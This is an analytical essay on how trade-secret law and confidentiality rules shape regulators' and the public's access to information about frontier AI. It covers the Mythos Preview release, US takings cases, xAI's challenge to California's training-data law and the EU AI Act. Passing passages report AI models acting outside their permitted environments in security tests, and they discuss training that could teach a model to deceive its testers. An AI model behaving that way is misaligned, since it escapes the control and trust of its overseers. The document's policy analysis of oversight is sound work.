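# Trade Secrecy and Public Scrutiny in the Oversight of Frontier AI

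## What regulators need to know about frontier AI, and why companies keep it secret

Governments and independent bodies that oversee frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, try to determine whether those systems pose serious risks and whether their developers have the risks under control. They need to know facts such as what a model can do, how much computing power trained it, and how well its safeguards hold up. A handful of companies hold most of this information and keep much of it secret, partly because disclosure would help rivals and criminals. A government can demand the information and promise not to publish it, as regulators of energy and chemicals have long done, but the public then has to trust the regulator without being able to check the information itself.

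On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gave its staff access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's internal systems. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, and explained why on 7 April in its *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

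The software's maintainers needed to know the exact flaws to repair them. Security agencies needed to know how strong the model was and how soon other developers would match it. Ordinary users had an interest in knowing that such a tool existed, but not in seeing the attacks published.

Anthropic largely chose who could use Claude Mythos. It gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). A company official told Axios that Anthropic had also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend US banks, power plants and other essential services (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). But two weeks later CISA still could not use the model, although the National Security Agency could (Axios, *Scoop*,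 2026). CISA obtained full access only around June (Defense One, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model by mid-April and published an assessment. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, though it had not had a chance to test anything (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*).

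### Models, tests, compute and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, sets it at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests.

Lawmakers often prefer a threshold that developers can check in advance, so they use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends this number as a stand-in for capability and risk that affects only the few companies able to afford such training runs. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and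 colleagues (2025) call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want legislators to be able to replace the measure itself as well as raise the number.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including things its developer would prefer it couldn't. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test at Anthropic. Researchers there counted how often a model could turn flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A security agency could act on those two figures without seeing the attack code.

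A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it tests for and manages severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (2026) has sections on external review and on redaction, the removal of parts of a document before publication. Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that a public framework gives outsiders something to hold the developer to.

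### The information at stake

Nine kinds of information matter most for oversight, and a regulator would put each to a different use.

| Information | What a regulator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights: the learned numbers that make up a model | Run its own tests, including tests with the safeguards off; check that the model on sale is the model the developer tested |
| Training methods and data | Trace a dangerous ability to its source; look for training that rewards deception |
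| Total training compute | Decide whether a legal threshold applies; anticipate how capable the next models will be |
| Data-centre facts: sites, chips, electricity use | Compare a declared compute figure with the hardware; notice an undeclared training run |
| Test results | Warn other agencies, ask for stronger safeguards or oppose a release |
| Test methods | Judge whether a reassuring result deserves belief; repeat the test |
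| Safeguard failures | Order a repair; ask other developers whether they have the same gap |
| Incidents | Warn the people affected; look for patterns across companies |
| Models in use only inside the company | See new capabilities before the public meets them; check the controls on models that no customer will ever see |

Developers' voluntary disclosures can be too vague for these purposes. In the System Card, for instance, Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos Preview as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which is not enough detail for a regulator to trace anything.

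Internal models are easy to overlook because many rules take effect when a company puts a product on the market. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the decision not to sell the model had left the EU on the sidelines. The Decoder notes, however, that EU guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. By August, Anthropic had another internal model that was somewhat more capable than its best public one. It had no plans to release this model and had not put it through its full set of pre-release tests.

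The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the risk report that revealed that model. The report also disclosed that, for eleven months, filters against help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. In February, with the gap still open, Anthropic had published a risk report that rated the danger of its models helping someone to build such weapons as very low. It now rates that past danger as low, and The Next Web quotes its explanation that the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. So a duty to hand over everything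 the company knew would not have exposed the gap in February. A regulator would have needed to inspect the systems or ask specifically whether the filters ran on the contractor platforms.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Nearly every reason a company or agency has for withholding such information is one of three: a competitor could use it, an attacker could use it, or it would embarrass the company or agency.

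Trade-secret law is concerned with competitors. It protects, roughly, information that has commercial value because its holder keeps it secret. This includes far more than weights and algorithms. Hattingh lists computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work, and argues that even the fact that a developer is pursuing some capability could qualify. Safety information is not exempt. If a developer invents a quick way to test for a dangerous ability, and a rival could copy it from a one-sentence description, the developer could lawfully redact the whole method, leaving readers with no means of judging the result. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of evaluators' past dealings with AI companies, who described arguments and redactions over material that was both valuable property and relevant to a model's risk.

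When attackers exploit disclosed information, the harm falls on third parties and can be immediate. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so the researchers withheld the details and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Instead they printed cryptographic hashes, short codes that are computed from a document and change if anyone alters it. Anthropic is to publish each document once the software's owner has repaired the flaw, or at the latest 135 days after the owner hears of it, and anyone can then use the hash to confirm that the document existed when the hash was printed. This secrecy has a stated reason, an end date and a way to check afterwards that the claim was honest, and few commercial secrecy claims have any of these.

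Embarrassment is harder to document because hardly anyone gives it as a reason for secrecy. A company that would rather not publish a bad result can usually argue that the result is a trade secret. Hattingh expects firms to make such arguments for "other, less valid, reasons", and notes that without a procedure to test them, the law in effect presumes every redaction valid. Agencies face the same temptation. An inspector who approved a system that later failed is unlikely to want the approval published, and can cite the system's security as a reason to withhold it.

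A single document can involve dangerous details, valuable methods and a company's own errors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, assesses whether the model might itself act harfully. Anthropic cut some passages because they could increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. To its credit, the company also admitted in the document that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that this standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable models. But readers have little means of knowing whether a passage missing elsewhere contained a dangerous detail, a valuable method or another error. Labelling the cuts only partly helps, because a commercially sensitive passage can also be part of the case for a model's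 safety. Anthropic marked one cut as protecting intellectual property in its argument that the good record of earlier models is some evidence that Mythos Preview has no hidden harmful goals.

### Who might be told

A company can share information without making it public. The most limited disclosure is to a regulator, which can act on the information and bind itself to keep it confidential. A company may also give access to vetted outside experts. Anthropic gave non-public material to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, so that it could review part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. This did not show that the finding was false, but a public reader would have had much less information with which to test it.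 How freely such experts may report is in dispute. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in autumn 2026, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

Legislators need enough information to judge whether the law works and whether the regulator is doing its job. In August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had gone beyond their limits in security tests. The company answered but did not release the logs. Casar (2026) replied that Anthropic had not told him how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, or whether anyone had informed the affected parties. Anthropic had assured him that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents,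 but Casar wrote that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" that claim without the logs.

Affected people, such as the owner of a system that a model has broken into, need a narrow set of facts quickly. Everyone else usually needs to know whether the authorities are acting competently, and a summary may be enough for that if someone independent can vouch for it.

The public's main legal tool in the United States is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to the records of federal agencies. An agency must release the records a requester asks for unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers classified national-security records, Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers certain internal deliberations. Exemption 4 matters most to companies because it covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial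 information, though the breadth of this category has changed over the years. If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the agency has to justify it. FOIA does not apply to companies or Congress, so the public can't use it to request a test report from a developer's own files. It does apply to the copy that the developer gives a federal regulator, so developers have a strong interest in how firmly the regulator can promise confidentiality.

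### A regulator that cannot see, and a public that cannot check

Oversight can fail because the regulator lacks information, as CISA and most of the European agencies did in April 2026. Access that depends on a company's goodwill can also lapse. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was due to receive Mythos in June. In September, however, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute that had tested Mythos Preview in the spring, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

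The opposite failure is a regulator that sees a great deal but whose own work nobody can check. In June 2026, the US government in effect took two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they returned (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House has since completed a framework for evaluating advanced models and plans to show the details only to participating companies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says officials have also told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on the models it reviews. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that officials at the centre, which now has a new name and nominal independence within the department, had been asked to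 report informally to a White House office. Without the centre's public reports, outsiders have little evidence to judge whether that arrangement has altered its findings.

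## When AI information is a trade secret, and whether a government may publish it

A US developer can raise two legal objections to the publication of a test report. The first is that the report contains trade secrets, which disclosure laws usually exempt. This objection can cover a wide range of information. If the law has no such exemption, the developer can argue that trade secrets are property and that the government may not destroy them without paying. Courts have accepted this argument in some cases and rejected it in others, and the outcome depends in large part on what the government promised when it collected the information.

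### What counts as a trade secret

American law has several definitions of a trade secret, but they generally require that the information be secret, that its holder take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that it have commercial value because competitors do not know it.

Information that is public, or that everyone in an industry knows, fails the first requirement, but a secret combination of known things can pass. Cigarette ingredient lists were an example in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. The public could find out every ingredient used somewhere in the industry, but not the full list for a particular brand. Manufacturers had analysed the chemistry of their competitors' brands and still could not reproduce them. A list of well-known public datasets could likewise be secret if it reveals which ones a developer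 chose and in what proportions.

The cigarette makers also took obvious precautions. Only a few employees at each company knew a complete formula, and suppliers signed confidentiality agreements and shipped their products in disguised packaging. AI companies have a harder task because they sell the product to anyone who wants it. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) discusses this problem. The companies usually keep the model on their own computers and let customers send it questions. Trade secret protection ends when the owner tells the secret to someone who has no duty to keep it, so a developer has a legitimate reason to ask outside evaluators for a confidentiality agreement.

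The third requirement, that the information be valuable because it is secret, decides most of the hard cases. Weights meet it easily, since a rival that obtained them would have the product without paying to train it. Yet nobody can fully explain what the weights do. Villasenor argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency* that designers should still be able to own such a secret, but must be able to describe it in enough detail before they can sue over its misuse.

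A safety test can qualify as a trade secret if it is new, but not if every laboratory already uses it. A company with a good claim to withhold the test method may still have a poor claim to withhold the score, because the score is separate information.

A failed experiment can also be valuable, because a rival that hears of it can avoid the same expense. But failed experiments fit less well under an older definition of a trade secret, which the US Supreme Court relied on in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the leading case on government disclosure. That definition covers information "used in one's business", and a company does not obviously use an experiment it has abandoned. This matters for safety because, in the abandoned experiment, a training method might have taught a model to deceive its testers.

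A poor test score has the weakest claim to trade-secret protection. In a footnote to the Monsanto decision, the Court reasoned that when published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and its maker loses sales, the loss comes from customers valuing the product less, not from competitors catching up, and so "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret". The footnote is about compensation, not the definition of a trade secret, but the same reasoning applies to the definition. If customers stop using a model because it scored badly on resisting requests for help with weapons, its developer has lost nothing that trade-secret law protects. To claim protection, the developer would have to show that rivals could learn something useful from the score, such as how a particular safeguard works.

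The mere fact that a model has some capability can be a trade secret for a while, because rivals who know that something is possible can invest in it with more confidence. The secrecy ends when the company announces the capability or sells a model that displays it. For example, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could attack web browsers, so that fact is no longer secret, though how Anthropic trained the model to do so may still be. The claim that a capability is secret is therefore strongest for models that a company uses only internally, which a regulator can learn about only from the company.

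### Why AI companies rely on secrecy

Patents and copyright protect inventions and writings that the public can see. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that neither fits AI development well. Copyright requires a human author, and weights are the product of a mathematical process. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define in an application, and abstract ideas, such as the description of a new algorithm, do not qualify. Much of the progress in AI comes instead from better data selection, more computing power, good management and accumulated know-how. Trade-secret law can protect all of these and is often the only protection available.

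Unlike a patent, however, a trade secret loses its protection once it is published. Outsiders can also recover a good deal from a model without any leak. In distillation, they collect a model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. In a membership inference attack, they use chosen questions to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. Musser adds that even a general account of how a company gathers data could help someone plant corrupted material where the company will collect it. This is a security risk as well as a commercial one.

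It is also hard to win compensation from a rival. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the case for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Because compensation is hard to win, companies will naturally resist publication from the start.

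### The property argument

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Applied to disclosure laws, the argument has three premises:

1. A trade secret is property.
2. Publishing a trade secret destroys it.
3. When a government destroys property without compensation, it takes that property unconstitutionally.

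If all three hold, a law that orders a developer to publish its secrets without payment is unconstitutional. Monsanto made a version of this argument against the federal pesticide law. To register a pesticide, the company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on health, safety and environmental effects, which had cost it more than $23.6 million to produce. The law let the EPA publish much of this data and use it when judging competitors' applications.

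The US Supreme Court accepted the first premise, that trade secrets are property. Whether something is property depends largely on state law, and Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, treated trade secrets as property. Owners can sell them, place them in a trust and lose them in bankruptcy. The premise is less secure elsewhere. Kilic (2024) recounts in *Into Uncharted Waters* that the United States tried to have trade secrets recognised as property in the world trade agreement on intellectual property. The negotiators settled on the term "undisclosed information" and put it under the rules on unfair competition. European legal systems generally do not treat trade secrets as exclusive property either. The US position is also a little strange, since Musser points out that the Constitution may not protect patents in the same way.

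The Court also accepted the second premise. The right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so the owner loses the property once others have the data, even if the data remain useful for developing new products. But the premise applies only when publication reveals the secret. Levine argues in *Trade Secrets with Secrets* that information about an AI system differs from a fracking fluid's formula because it can be disclosed without exposing how the system works. A published summary of a model's tests, for example, might not reveal its developer's secrets.

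The third premise is too broad. Courts find a taking automatically in some cases, such as when a regulation removes all economic use of a piece of land. In most other cases they weigh three factors: the economic impact, the character of the government's action, and whether the action upsets "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning beliefs about the law that an owner could reasonably rely on when investing. In Monsanto's case the Court found the last factor decisive. Congress had changed the pesticide law twice, so what the company could reasonably expect depended on when it had submitted the data.

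| Date of submission | The law at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide law did not mention disclosure of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, which the EPA could not then publish or use for competitors | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and the company had marked them |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could publish most health, safety and environmental data | No |

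The same kind of toxicity study could thus appear in all three rows. In the middle period, Monsanto submitted its data under an explicit guarantee, and Congress could not withdraw that guarantee without paying compensation. From October 1978, the company knew the terms, and if it disliked them, it could keep its data and sell the pesticide only abroad.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the earliest data. The Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without authority, and she could not see why this created a weaker expectation of confidentiality than the pesticide law's own promise. Her objection is a good one, and it matters for AI because the Act covers secrets given to any federal agency. But the majority held that a general penalty for unauthorised disclosure is not a promise of confidentiality to the company.

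Monsanto also failed to get the order it wanted against publication. The Court found no constitutional defect in the pesticide law and vacated the lower court's ban on enforcing it, although Hattingh describes the Court as having struck down part of the law. The EPA could publish even data from the middle period, and Monsanto could then sue the federal government for compensation. If a federal AI regulator broke a promise of secrecy, the government would more likely have to pay compensation than be barred from publishing.

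The Court also rejected the lower court's view that publication served no purpose once the EPA had approved a product and its label. It said that publication can be "an effective check on the decisionmaking processes of EPA" and can help people judge risks specific to their own use of a product. Both reasons would apply to a government's review of an AI model.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

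Only one court has used the property argument to block a disclosure law of this kind outright. In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish the information if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. Several companies sued before handing over any information. In 2002 the First Circuit ruled for them two to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

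Judge Juan Torruella weighed all three factors. The companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets, and their potential loss was enormous because some of the brands were worth billions of dollars. The character of the law decided the matter for him, because it would destroy the secrets for what he called a "speculative public gain". He objected particularly to the law's use of the word "could". He also doubted that a full list would help smokers much, since they might overlook a dangerous ingredient in the middle of it. He said he might have reconsidered if the law had been better tailored to protecting health.

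Judge Bruce Selya thought most of this weighing was unnecessary. He read the Monsanto decision to mean that a government that reveals a secret must pay the owner if the owner reasonably expected to keep it, however good the government's reasons. He also saw no principled reason to limit automatic takings to land. Torruella had been reluctant to apply a rule about land to a case about secrets, but he left the question open.

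Suppose a state ordered developers to publish any finding that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, with the technical details removed. Under Torruella's approach, the state could defend the law by showing that publication reduces the risk and that a narrower rule would not be enough. Under Selya's, that evidence would be irrelevant, and the state would have to argue that the finding is not a trade secret or that the developer had no reasonable expectation of keeping it secret. Because the two judges share no reasoning, other courts have little to follow.

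The dissenting judge, Kermit Lipez, agreed that publishing whole lists would almost certainly be a taking. But Massachusetts had not yet published anything and might choose to name only a few harmful ingredients, which would not let anyone copy a cigarette. He would have let the law stand and allowed the companies to challenge particular disclosures later. His approach seems to suit AI safety reports better, because one law might cover both a harmless summary and a complete training recipe.

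Musser attributes the outcome to the lack of any way for the companies to claim compensation, and recommends that AI disclosure laws provide one, such as arbitration. Torruella instead explained in a footnote that Massachusetts had failed to argue on appeal that a court does not normally block a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. Musser's recommendation is still sensible, especially for states, because the federal statute that Monsanto could use covers only claims against the United States. But the arbitration scheme in the pesticide law covered competitors' use of data, not publication. A scheme for AI would have to set a price for a secret that publication had made available to every competitor, and public money would have to cover that price.

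### Disclosure as the price of a licence

A government might avoid the problem by making disclosure a condition of something the company wants. The US Supreme Court endorsed a version of this in 1984. It held that handing over data in exchange for the benefits of registration "can hardly be called a taking" if the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

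Musser reports that some scholars think a company has no later claim if the government never promised secrecy. Others invoke the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to demand that people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. On their view, a licence that requires a company to give up its property is such a demand, even if the company knew the condition in advance.

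The disagreement is about what the company could do without the government's permission. Torruella compared selling a lawful product to building on one's own land, which is not a favour from the state. He reasoned that Monsanto had received more than permission to sell, because it got a registration and, for new ingredients, ten years in which competitors could not rely on its data. Massachusetts offered tobacco companies only continued access to its market. The 1984 decision has looser language, however, and the Court stressed that the government may restrict pesticide sales in the first place.

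A law has better prospects if it offers developers more than permission to keep selling their models. A law that offered only that permission would resemble the Massachusetts law. Hattingh describes a federal proposal that would shield developers from some liability if they publish specified information. They could redact trade secrets only if the secrets were unrelated to safety. A company that preferred secrecy could decline the shield and face the ordinary risk of lawsuits.

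### xAI and California's training-data law

The first major test for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind their models. The summary must cover details such as where the data came from, who owns them, how the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. The law's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted to let consumers compare competing systems.

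xAI sued three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". In a later motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it added that the summaries would give competitors a roadmap to its methods.

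On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As Musser explains, xAI had not shown that the summaries threatened any actual trade secret. The property argument therefore failed, for now, at the second premise. The judge did not have to decide whether California may publish a real trade secret. A law requiring exact proportions or filtering methods would raise that question much more directly.

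xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and argued its case there on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* In the meantime California can enforce the law.

The free speech argument may be the more consequential part of the appeal. xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, and wants the court to apply the strictest test, which few laws survive. California replies that the summaries are ordinary commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A company can raise the speech argument even when it has no secret to lose. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* concludes that a win for xAI on this point could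 endanger nearly any disclosure law, while a win on its property claim would probably threaten fewer.

### Telling only the regulator

A company that gives a secret to a regulator in confidence has a much weaker property claim, because competitors still do not know the secret and the company can still sue anyone who steals it. Texas, like Massachusetts, required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, but it barred publication of trade secrets. The companies complied and never challenged the Texas law. Torruella cited this as evidence that Massachusetts could study the health effects without publishing whole ingredient lists. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticise the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish confidential disclosure to regulators from disclosure to the public.

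A regulator could still harm a company by using its secrets to help a rival. Monsanto also complained that the EPA would rely on its studies when approving competitors' products, and the Court held that this too could be a taking if it broke the promise the government made between 1972 and 1978. An AI regulator might face a similar claim if it promised to use one developer's research only to review that developer, and then accepted the research as proof that another company's safeguard works.

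Confidentiality also needs a firmer basis than an agency's habits. The Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law", and Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* warns companies that a new transparency statute could authorize disclosure. Other statutes differ by agency. The National Transportation Safety Board may publish accident data that contain trade secrets, while the Federal Trade Commission faces restrictions on releasing trade secrets.

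An unconditional promise of secrecy makes companies more willing to hand over information, but a later government may have to compensate them if it decides that the public must see some of it. Hattingh worries that state AI laws with unqualified trade-secret exemptions are already leading developers to expect permanent secrecy. Musser suggests that where governments require disclosure in return for a benefit such as a licence, they should not promise continued secrecy. That would make a later publication easier to defend, but the Massachusetts law failed partly because it made no lasting promise, so companies forced to submit their lists would have lost control of them.

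The safest course is probably to promise confidentiality and state the exceptions from the start. The 1978 pesticide law is a usable model. It generally kept manufacturing processes secret, but allowed the EPA to publish them where necessary to protect against "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". It also let members of the public see safety data, but barred the agency from giving the data to representatives of multinational pesticide companies, the most likely competitors, without the submitter's consent.

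### The case against broad exceptions

Some scholars would instead narrow trade-secret protection itself. Kilic argues that the law now overprotects source code, algorithms and training data, and calls for public-interest exceptions like those in other areas of intellectual property. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, also want the public to understand AI better, but they argue that excluding areas of significant public interest from trade-secret law would probably create uncertainty, cover too much and be ineffective.

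The Massachusetts law had all three faults. Companies could not predict what the state would decide "could" reduce risks to health. The law covered whole recipes, though only a few ingredients were the concern. A smoker with a complete list might still not have known which ingredients to worry about. An AI law that exempted all "safety information" from trade secret protection could have the same faults, since almost anything about how a developer trains a model bears on its safety.

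Keller and Aplin would rather involve third parties in AI transparency and develop forms of stewardship in the public interest. Outside experts could then examine material that a company would never publish, and could adapt their questions as the technology changes, while a fixed list of exceptions would stay the same. Their involvement can make a broad exception less necessary, but experts who find something alarming need permission to tell people about it. The law therefore still needs a narrow exception that specifies which findings they may publish over the company's objection.

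## Giving full information to the regulator in confidence

Confidential submission means giving information in full to a regulator that has a legal duty not to publish it. Developers have a weaker property claim against this than against publication. The largest attempt to oversee frontier AI this way is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act calls these companies providers, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them.

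### The technical file

Under Article 53, every provider must write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date, with an exception for some open-source models. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, energy use, and the amount of computation used in training. The provider must send this file only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

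Compute also helps determine which providers face stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the threshold common in American proposals. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will, so the notice may arrive while the model is still in training. The technical file for these models must also describe the provider's tests and their results. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks, guard the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

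Firms that build products on the model are entitled to less than the AI Office, and the public to less again.

| Information | AI Office | Firms that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | On request | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Architecture and size | On request | Yes, subject to trade secrets | Nothing required |
| Training data | Origin, selection and main characteristics, on request | Type, origin and curation, subject to trade secrets | A summary on an official template |
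| Test results | On request | Enough to understand what the model can and cannot do | Nothing in the Act; sometimes a summary under the Code of Practice |
| Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk. An outsider can infer from the list that a model probably passed the compute threshold, but not by how much.

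### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess risks but gives little guidance on how to write up the assessment. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

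The safety chapter requires companies to send the AI Office two documents. The first is the company's safety framework, due within five business days of the company confirming it. The second is a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. Both documents must be unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions.

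In the Model Report, the company describes the model, argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and states what would undermine that argument. It attaches any reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there are none. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which help officials interpret the results. For example, a low score on a test of hacking ability could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to try, or that the testing software broke, and an official who reads the samples can often tell which.

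The AI Office does not approve the report before release, so a company can launch a model while officials are still reading. The company publishes shortened versions of the framework and the report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike outside readers, the AI Office can compare the full and shortened versions and see whether the company cut something for a bad reason.

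### Requests, evaluations and fines

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. The Commission can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including access to source code. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Neither article requires the provider to hand over a copy of the weights, and inspectors can in principle work on the provider's own machines.

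A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt these steps. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that a simple majority of the panel can send the Commission an alert about a model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, with the backing of a third of its members.

The Commission can then order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the safety rules, refuses access to its model, or gives incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (see also Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider could be fined for a mistake like the one in Anthropic's February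 2026 risk report, which overlooked the contractor platforms, only if the provider had been negligent.

The AI Office has stronger powers over finished products than over models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave it new powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, whose maker also developed the underlying model. Officials may enter the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms, and they can impose recurring penalties until the company complies. The 2024 Act contains no right of entry for models. Even for products, that right covers only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their work elsewhere.

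### What Article 78 promises

In return for what the provider discloses, Article 78 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*) requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and source code in particular, but also national security and the effectiveness of their own investigations. They may request only data that are "strictly necessary", and must keep the data secure and delete them once they are no longer needed for the original purpose.

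The promise of confidentiality has exceptions. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. Trade secrets are also not protected in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the general public interest. A journalist or whistleblower could therefore have a defence for revealing a secret, but these exceptions do not oblige the AI Office to publish anything.

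Article 78 also has no procedure for deciding whether something is a trade secret. A provider does not have to justify the claim when it submits a document, and nobody has to review the claim by a set deadline. EU competition law has gone further. Oxford Law Blogs cite a 2024 German ruling in which the court considered whether disclosing a secret was suitable, necessary and appropriate. They also cite confidentiality rings, which let named people see evidence withheld from everyone else. The Omnibus provides for rules on "negotiated disclosure of information", but these are for the AI Office's cases about products.

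### The first four months of enforcement

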